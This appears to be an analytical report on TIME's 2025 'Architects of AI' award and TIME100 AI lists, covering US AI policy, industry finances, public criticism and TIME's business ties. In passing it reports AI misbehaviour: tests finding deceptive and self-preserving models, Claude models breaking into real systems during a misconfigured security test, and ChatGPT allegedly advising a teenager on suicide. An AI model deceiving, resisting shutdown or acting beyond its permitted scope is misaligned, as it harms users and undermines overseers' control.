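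Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's July AI Action Plan, said that most people in the administration thought the idea of AI rapidly improving itself was overblown. The plan never mentions AGI or the risk of losing control of superhuman systems, but it describes the most advanced AI as "poorly understood" and calls for research into how to interpret and control it. The administration's position was therefore less dismissive than some of its speeches.

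### The December cover story

Three months later, Campbell and colleagues described that policy in much more detail. They traced it partly to DeepSeek's January model, which Ball called "a wake-up call". In his first week in office, Trump revoked Biden's more cautious AI policy. His administration later exempted much AI hardware from tariffs, dropped investigations of technology companies and offered OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic and Google defence contracts worth up to $200 million each. It also tried to stop states from making their own AI rules, which angered some Republicans. Senator Josh Hawley asked whether it was "worth killing our own children" to get ahead of China.

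The Trump administration wanted to sell China chips somewhat worse than the best American ones, so that Chinese developers would stay dependent on American technology. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in July that the aim was to get them "addicted". China responded by banning Nvidia's chips. By then Huawei's chips outperformed the best that Nvidia could legally sell there, so on 8 December Trump said he would allow Nvidia to sell more powerful ones, with the government taking a 25% cut.

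The policy makes sense only if Chinese companies remain dependent on Nvidia. But Campbell and colleagues report that self-sufficiency had become Beijing's guiding aim and that Huawei was catching up. If they are right, the exports could help China build better AI now without stopping it from replacing Nvidia later. However, Robin Li of Baidu told TIME that China was still "a few years behind on chips", which would give Chinese companies a reason to keep buying from Nvidia for a while.

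The cover story is most sceptical about the AI companies' finances. Meta, Google, Amazon and Oracle borrowed $108 billion in 2025, more than three times their average over the previous nine years. Nvidia said it would invest $100 billion in OpenAI, OpenAI announced a data-centre deal with Oracle worth more than $300 billion, and Oracle planned to fill the data centres with Nvidia's chips. Each announcement raised share prices, although much of the money would circulate among the same few companies.

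AI companies would need the equivalent of $34.72 a month from every iPhone user in the world to justify the spending, according to a J.P. Morgan analyst. OpenAI expected to lose $9 billion in 2025. Some economists calculated that the United States might have fallen into recession without the construction boom, so the economic risk extended beyond the technology industry. Campbell and colleagues also cite an MIT study that found 95% of companies had so far earned nothing from their AI projects, though they rightly call the study highly debated.

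TIME covered the case of Adam Raine at length. Raine, a 16-year-old from California, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024, later confided in it about anxiety and suicidal thoughts, and died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI in August. Their complaint includes chat logs that appear to show ChatGPT giving him advice about suicide and about hiding earlier attempts from them. In a legal filing, OpenAI attributed the death to Raine's "misuse" of the product. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was more forthcoming with TIME, saying that the company had given too much weight to certain signals from users when it trained its models. He was talking about the general tendency of chatbots to flatter people, not about Raine's case, but Raine's version of ChatGPT had this tendency to an unusual degree.

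The cover story is less careful with OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of ChatGPT users in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 people. Campbell and colleagues write that some half a million people were "regularly exhibiting mania or psychosis on the platform". The arithmetic is right, but OpenAI counted possible signs, not diagnoses, and a weekly figure doesn't show whether the same people reappear every week or how many became ill because of ChatGPT. Even so, OpenAI's description of such conversations as "extremely rare" is hardly reassuring for a product with so many users.

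The public favoured a much more cautious approach to AI than the government's. Several polls found that Americans preferred safer AI development, even if it was slower. In a September Pew survey, they expected AI to worsen people's ability to think creatively and form relationships. AI was also beginning to affect elections. John McAuliff won a seat in Virginia's legislature that Democrats had not held for decades, after a campaign about the growth of data centres.

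TIME published four essays with the cover story, including one by Yoshua Bengio titled *We're Not Ready for AI's Risks*. Bengio wrote that several developers had reported that their models crossed new biological risk thresholds over the summer, and that tests had found deceptive and self-preserving behaviour. He argued for making AI safe by design instead of correcting problems after dangerous abilities appear. He was increasingly optimistic that technical solutions exist, but unsure that they would come in time.

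Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of deep learning, compared AI's effects to those of the Industrial Revolution, but on a much faster timescale. His essay appeared on TIME's website as *AI Is the Next Industrial Revolution* and in print under the gloomier title *We May Survive* (Hinton, 2025). Fei-Fei Li, who was also on the cover, wrote *Spatial Intelligence Is AI's Next Frontier* for TIME, and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt wrote *How the U.S. Can Win the AI Race*.

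### Had the warnings quieted?

Near the end of the cover story, Campbell and colleagues write that warnings of human extinction had "mostly quieted" and that AI's leaders now treated "doomers" as a punch line. They add that even optimistic leaders still gave some warnings, and quote Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said that nobody knew enough to quantify the risk and that controlling AI might be much easier than expected, but that the risk was still significant. But Campbell and colleagues conclude that the risk-averse were "no longer in the driver's seat".

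The claim that people warning about AI had gone quiet was doubtful even in December 2025, though they had lost influence in Washington. On 1 October Fortune (2025) published Bengio's argument that even a 1% chance of an event as bad as extinction would be unacceptable. TIME's page of Billy Perrigo's articles lists one from that autumn on a call by 700 people, including Prince Harry and Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, to halt research on superintelligence. Bengio's essay in TIME's own package repeated the warning that AI could escape human control.

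The claim about who was in control is better supported, at least for the American government. The officials who had planned for AGI under Sullivan were out of power, and in February Vice President J.D. Vance told an audience in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. But the cover story makes the change sound too recent by saying a debate about responsible use gave way to a sprint "this year". Perrigo and Chow had already written a TIME cover story called "The AI Arms Race Is Changing Everything" in February 2023. Companies also still exercised some caution, as Anthropic's treatment of Opus 4 showed.

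Events in 2026 made the description look more dated. By August, TIME's list included Bernie Sanders, who wanted to stop the development of superintelligence. In July, Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the connection open. The models treated the real systems as part of the exercise and used basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords.

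This is poor evidence that AI will try to escape human control, because the models had been given false information about where they were. Anthropic also said the safeguards on its public products would have blocked the behaviour. But the incident weakens the complaint that dangerous behaviour appears only in contrived experiments, since a mistake in setting up a test was enough to let the models damage the security of systems outside it.

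## What were the choices criticised for, and how strong are the criticisms?

Most critics of the December award reacted to a picture, a title and a short citation, and said little about the long and often unflattering article that accompanied them. Critics of the August list mainly objected to who was missing and what companies do with a place on it. TIME's business ties raise questions about both choices.

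### Executives in place of ironworkers

Hyperallergic, an online art magazine, objected that Seiler's painting replaced the workers in a famous 1932 photograph with executives. The workers did dangerous jobs for which they got little credit. The executives sit with laptops and phones, and in the article's view they profit from today's version of the same exploitation. The gap in wealth is large. Catalini (2025), in *'Architects of AI' named Time magazine's 2025 person of the year*, reported for the Associated Press that Musk, Zuckerberg, Huang, Altman and Su had a combined fortune of $870 billion, according to Forbes's estimates, much of it gained during the previous three years of enthusiasm for AI.

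The best reply is in the same Hyperallergic article, which concedes that the photograph was itself publicity for Rockefeller Center, a very rich family's project. TIME therefore adapted an image that was already promotional. But the original at least promoted the building by showing the workers who were putting it up.

The painting also fits badly with TIME's title. Architects draw the plans and ironworkers put up the steel, so a picture of architects in the ironworkers' seats was likely to look as if they were taking credit for the ironworkers' work. Crowther's cover, which shows a crowd of workers on scaffolding, mostly avoids this problem.

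Other complaints were about quality. Leeman's *Time Magazine Skewered Over 'Person of the Year' Reveal* quotes the technology analyst James Wester, who called the painting "Derivative, badly done" and asked why TIME had not used an architectural drawing of AI. TheWrap's *Jimmy Kimmel Rips Into Time's AI-Centric Person of the Year Cover* reports that the comedian said it looked like "photoshop from 2007" and found that ironic given what AI can do with images. These complaints are matters of taste. Hyperallergic gave TIME some credit for hiring a human illustrator.

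### Credit for company heads

Improve the News' *Time names AI architects as Person of the Year* states the second objection, that the award celebrates chief executives instead of the engineers and researchers who built the technology. Many commenters on TIME's Instagram post made the same complaint.

This description is unfair to some of the eight. Demis Hassabis shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, and Fei-Fei Li led the creation of ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled pictures that researchers used to train and compare image-recognition systems. The description fits Zuckerberg and Musk better, since their main contributions to AI have been money, hiring and decisions about products.

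TIME's Andrew Chow gave a good reply the following week on the New York radio station WNYC, in *Time's 'Person' of the Year*. He attributed AI's effects in 2025 to "the decisions of a handful of AI billionaires", who put the technology into homes, schools and businesses and spent enough on infrastructure to place themselves at the centre of the economy. An engineer at OpenAI may have done more than Altman to improve a model, but did not decide to release it to hundreds of millions of people. On this argument, the executives belong on the cover because they were in charge, regardless of who invented the technology.

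Jacobs's letter instead credits those who "imagined, designed, and built AI". The objection is strong against that wording but fairly weak against the choice of people. TIME could have avoided most of this criticism by describing the eight as the people who decided how AI would be used.

Hyperallergic extends the objection to everyone whose writing, pictures and conversations became training material, with or without their consent, and asks whether we are all "unwilling Architects". Jacobs almost agrees, writing of AI in his letter that "our work has trained it and sustained it". A caller to the radio programme had written a memoir and joined a lawsuit against Anthropic, believing that the company had used the book without permission. Chow replied that AI companies undeniably train on a lot of copyrighted material, and that courts would have to decide whether this is legal.

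This criticism is too broad to work as an argument about Person of the Year. If everyone who ever posted online is an architect, the title no longer distinguishes anyone, and TIME had already given the award to "You" in 2006. The criticism is stronger as a complaint about money, because most of the people who supplied the material received none of the $870 billion.

### Honouring people whose products may do harm

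Anthony Aguirre, director of the AI safety non-profit Future of Life Institute, told the Associated Press that leading AI companies were "working feverishly to replace humans in every facet of life", and that the effect on society could be catastrophic without guardrails. He was warning about the industry more than criticising TIME, but his warning explains why the award bothered people.

Kimmel's studio audience booed when he announced the result, and he called the group "the eight dorks of the apocalypse". He also asked whether architects usually have no idea how their building works, or whether it will one day rise up and try to kill them. The joke's first point, that AI's builders don't know how it works, is close to the expert view, as even the Trump administration's AI Action Plan acknowledged.

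TIME usually replies that the award marks influence. Chow made this point twice on the radio, adding that the harms were "really central to what we're reporting". Thomas Husson, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, thought the choice made sense because 2025 was the year AI spread from early adopters to a critical mass of ordinary consumers. Hyperallergic's writer also accepted influence as the criterion, admitting "to my own dismay" that the people on the cover had influenced the writer's life.

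Leeman quotes the BBC's Alex Foster, who saw a "non-zero chance" that people would come to think of the 2025 issue as they do of those for 1938 and 1942, when TIME chose Hitler and Stalin. The comparison partly undermines the criticism, because those two issues are the best evidence that TIME does not give the award for virtue.

But the comparison also reveals a weakness in TIME's reply. The cover for 1938 showed Hitler as a small figure playing an enormous organ, with his victims hanging from a wheel above him. It was clearly not a tribute. The 2025 citation reads as thanks to the Architects for "delivering the age of thinking machines" and for "transforming the present and transcending the possible". Its only hint of harm is the word "worrying", which is paired with "wowing". "Transcending the possible" is praise and isn't literally true, so an editor who wanted only to record influence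 would not have written it.

So the reply justifies choosing these people, but not the tone of the citation. Jacobs was more sober on NBC's *Today* programme that morning. According to TheWrap, he said the builders of AI had stopped debating how to create it and started racing to deploy it, with "enormous consequences for society". He also repeated his letter's comparison with the Gilded Age. A citation in that tone would have been much easier to defend.

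### Arbitrary choices and corporate publicity

TIME left Elon Musk off the TIME100 AI in 2024, more than a year after he founded xAI, but included him as a Leader in 2025. His influence grew in 2025 because he spent part of the year working for the Trump administration, but it is hard to believe that 100 other people had more influence on AI in 2024. The most likely explanation is the list's high turnover, so a person's absence does not necessarily mean that TIME judged them unimportant.

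Satya Nadella's absence from the beam is harder to explain. He runs Microsoft, which owned roughly 27% of OpenAI by then and was one of the biggest spenders on AI infrastructure. He was not among the 23 Leaders in August either, although TIME's list included Andy Jassy of Amazon. It isn't obvious what rule would include the head of AMD, Nvidia's much smaller rival in AI chips, but leave out the head of Microsoft. Chow responded on the radio that TIME had not meant to be exclusive: "we didn't name like these are the eight." That makes any omission less important, but Chow was also conceding that the cover was partly a matter of composition.

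Leeman reports that supporters of Trump were upset that TIME had not chosen Charlie Kirk, the conservative activist who was assassinated that September.

The State of AI argues that the problem with the 2026 list is the word "influential". Liang Mong Song of SMIC is on the list because his decisions limit what China can manufacture, and Paris Hilton because many people hear what she says about AI. Both may deserve a profile, but their kinds of influence are so different that a single list cannot really compare them. This criticism seems right, and it applies equally to the 2025 list, which included both the head of TSMC and a music producer.

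Companies then present being chosen for influence as an award for merit. Cognizant (2025), an information-technology company, announced that the list "honors" the "visionary leadership" of its chief executive, Ravi Kumar S. Mobileye's *Prof. Amnon Shashua Named to TIME100 AI List* (2025) says the head of the driver-assistance company was recognised for "broad contributions across real-world applications of AI". Both announcements came out on the same day as the list.

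TIME cannot control what companies write about themselves, but it did encourage them. Its press release describes the honorees as people "who are building our AI future" and announces a dinner to spotlight "leaders, innovators, and visionaries". Inviting the people on the list to a celebration makes it hard to argue that the list only measures influence.

### TIME's business ties

The most serious objection is that TIME had commercial relationships with companies it was judging. Most of these ties are public, and TIME announced several of them.

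TIME and OpenAI announced a multi-year agreement on 27 June 2024. OpenAI's *Strategic Content Partnership with TIME* (2024) says OpenAI would gain access to 101 years of TIME's archives, to improve its products and to display in answers to users. TIME (2024) added that those answers would cite and link to the original articles. Axios' report on the award, *AI architects are Time magazine's 2025 "Person of the Year"* (2025), says the archive would also help train OpenAI's models. When Jacobs wrote in his letter that "our work has trained it", he did not mention that TIME is one of the relatively few publications paid by an AI company for their work.

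TIME also had agreements with Amazon, Perplexity and ProRata.AI. Critics of such deals say they let AI companies "pick winners" in the news industry, according to the Columbia Journalism Review's *An AI Chatbot Joins Time* (2024). The New York Times, by contrast, sued OpenAI. According to the same article, OpenAI had reportedly spent $300 million on deals with publishers, including $250 million for the owner of the New York Post. That would leave only $50 million for TIME and all the other publishers, though the total may omit deals whose price never became public.

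The partnership with Scale AI, a company that prepares training data and builds AI software for businesses, went further than licensing. The two companies released a chatbot for Person of the Year in December 2024. On 10 November 2025, a month before the award, they launched an "agent" that answers questions and produces summaries and audio from about 750,000 items in TIME's archive. Axios' *Time launches new AI agent* (2025) reports that TIME was not charging for it yet but hoped to attract sponsors and perhaps license it to other publishers. "We'd like to have an enterprise technology business, right?" Jacobs said. Meta had bought 49% of Scale AI in June and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, who was on the August list.

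The best-known conflict of interest is that of Marc Benioff, who owns TIME and heads Salesforce. Salesforce sells AI products and has invested in Anthropic, whose chief executive appears on the "Architects of AI" cover. TIME also named a Salesforce executive on its AI list two years in a row, Silvio Savarese in 2024 and Adam Evans in 2025. Catalini reports that Benioff has repeatedly said he doesn't get involved in TIME's editorial decisions. But he does write for the magazine. His author page, Time's *Marc Benioff*, lists both of his roles and an article on AI in health care from 10 September 2025.

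| Tie | Honorees it concerns | Where TIME disclosed it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Licensing agreement with OpenAI | Sam Altman, Fidji Simo | Its 2024 announcement and the December cover story |
| Licensing agreement with Amazon | Andy Jassy | The December cover story |
| Technology partnership with Scale AI | Alexandr Wang, and indirectly Mark Zuckerberg | Announcements of the chatbot and the agent, but not the cover story |
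| Benioff's post at Salesforce, and its stake in Anthropic | Adam Evans, Dario Amodei | The December cover story |
| Sponsorship of the October dinner | Ravi Kumar S., Cristiano Amon | The August press release |

The disclosures in the cover story are good because Campbell and colleagues put each in brackets next to the passage it concerns, where readers will see it. The Amazon note, for example, follows the sentence about spending on data centres. Jacobs's letter, which explains the choice itself, contains no disclosures. Chow also did not mention Salesforce's stake in Anthropic when he said on the radio that most of the labs "beside Anthropic" had cast safety aside that year. He did hedge, saying that Anthropic was focused on safety "or at least that's what their messaging is", and a live interview leaves little room for disclosures. But a listener would want to know about the investment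 when judging that remark.

A conflict of interest gives someone a reason to favour a company. Evidence of actual influence would be, for example, a message from an owner or advertiser asking for someone to be included, or a critical story that editors dropped. No such evidence has come to light. The cover story also reported at length on Adam Raine's death and mentioned Amazon's plans to replace half a million jobs with robots, which counts against influence.

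The most prominent choices can also be explained without business ties, since almost any editor would have put Altman and Huang on a list of influential people in AI. If the ties affected the list, they most likely did so in marginal cases such as Evans and Kumar.

Kumar's case is the more interesting because his company sponsored the dinner. So did Qualcomm, whose chief executive was also a Leader. But the premier partner, PepsiCo, and the fourth sponsor, the investment firm General Catalyst, had nobody among the Leaders or Innovators. TIME announced the sponsors together with the list, so it had presumably agreed terms before publication, but a company might well sponsor a dinner because it has learned that its chief executive will be a guest of honour. The overlap looks bad, but it is weak evidence that sponsorship influenced the choices. TIME's *Ravi Kumar S* (2026) shows that TIME chose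 him again the following year, when most honorees were new and Cognizant was again a sponsor.

The State of AI says it has seen nothing to suggest that sponsors affect who gets named. It is concerned that TIME has built a business around bringing the AI industry together, and that "the list is what fills the room". In 2026 this business included events in Davos, Cannes, New York and San Francisco, with a forum in Washington to follow. TIME held such events earlier too. Its *Celebrating top women working on artificial intelligence* (2023) describes a dinner that Meta presented weeks after the first list came out.

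This criticism is stronger than any suspicion about a particular name because it doesn't require anyone to have behaved improperly. TIME earns money when AI executives want to attend its events and AI companies want its archive, so it has a continuing reason to treat them as important, even when its reporters are hard on them. The editor's own hopes for a technology business further weaken the separation between newsroom and company. These business interests may also help explain why a critical cover story ended up with such a flattering citation, though that is a guess.

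### Outside funding for AI reporters

A separate complaint is that people who worry about AI fund some of the journalism about it. The Tarbell Fellowship pays for journalists to spend nine months covering AI at established newsrooms. *Tarbell Fellowship 2025*, a call for applicants, names TIME as a host and describes journalism as a career neglected by people who want to reduce the risks of advanced AI. *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, a fundraising page on Manifund, says Tarbell wants every major newsroom to have reporters who deeply understand AI's "societal-scale risks".

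Opponents see this as a way to buy coverage. Semafor's *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* reports that OpenAI complained about an October NBC article by a Tarbell-funded reporter. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* points to donors such as Aguirre's Future of Life Institute. Tarbell replied that it keeps a "strict firewall" between its funding and what its fellows write.

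Harry Booth and Tharin Pillay came to TIME through a fellowship, probably Tarbell's. It is unclear whether the fellowship still paid either of them in 2025, but they wrote 11 of the 23 profiles in the Leaders category that year, and Booth reported the British lawmakers' complaint about Google DeepMind.

The 2025 list seems to have included fewer safety researchers than the previous one, whereas one would expect more if the money had led TIME to give more weight to AI risk. Booth and Pillay also contributed reporting to the December cover story, which said that warnings of human extinction had mostly quieted.
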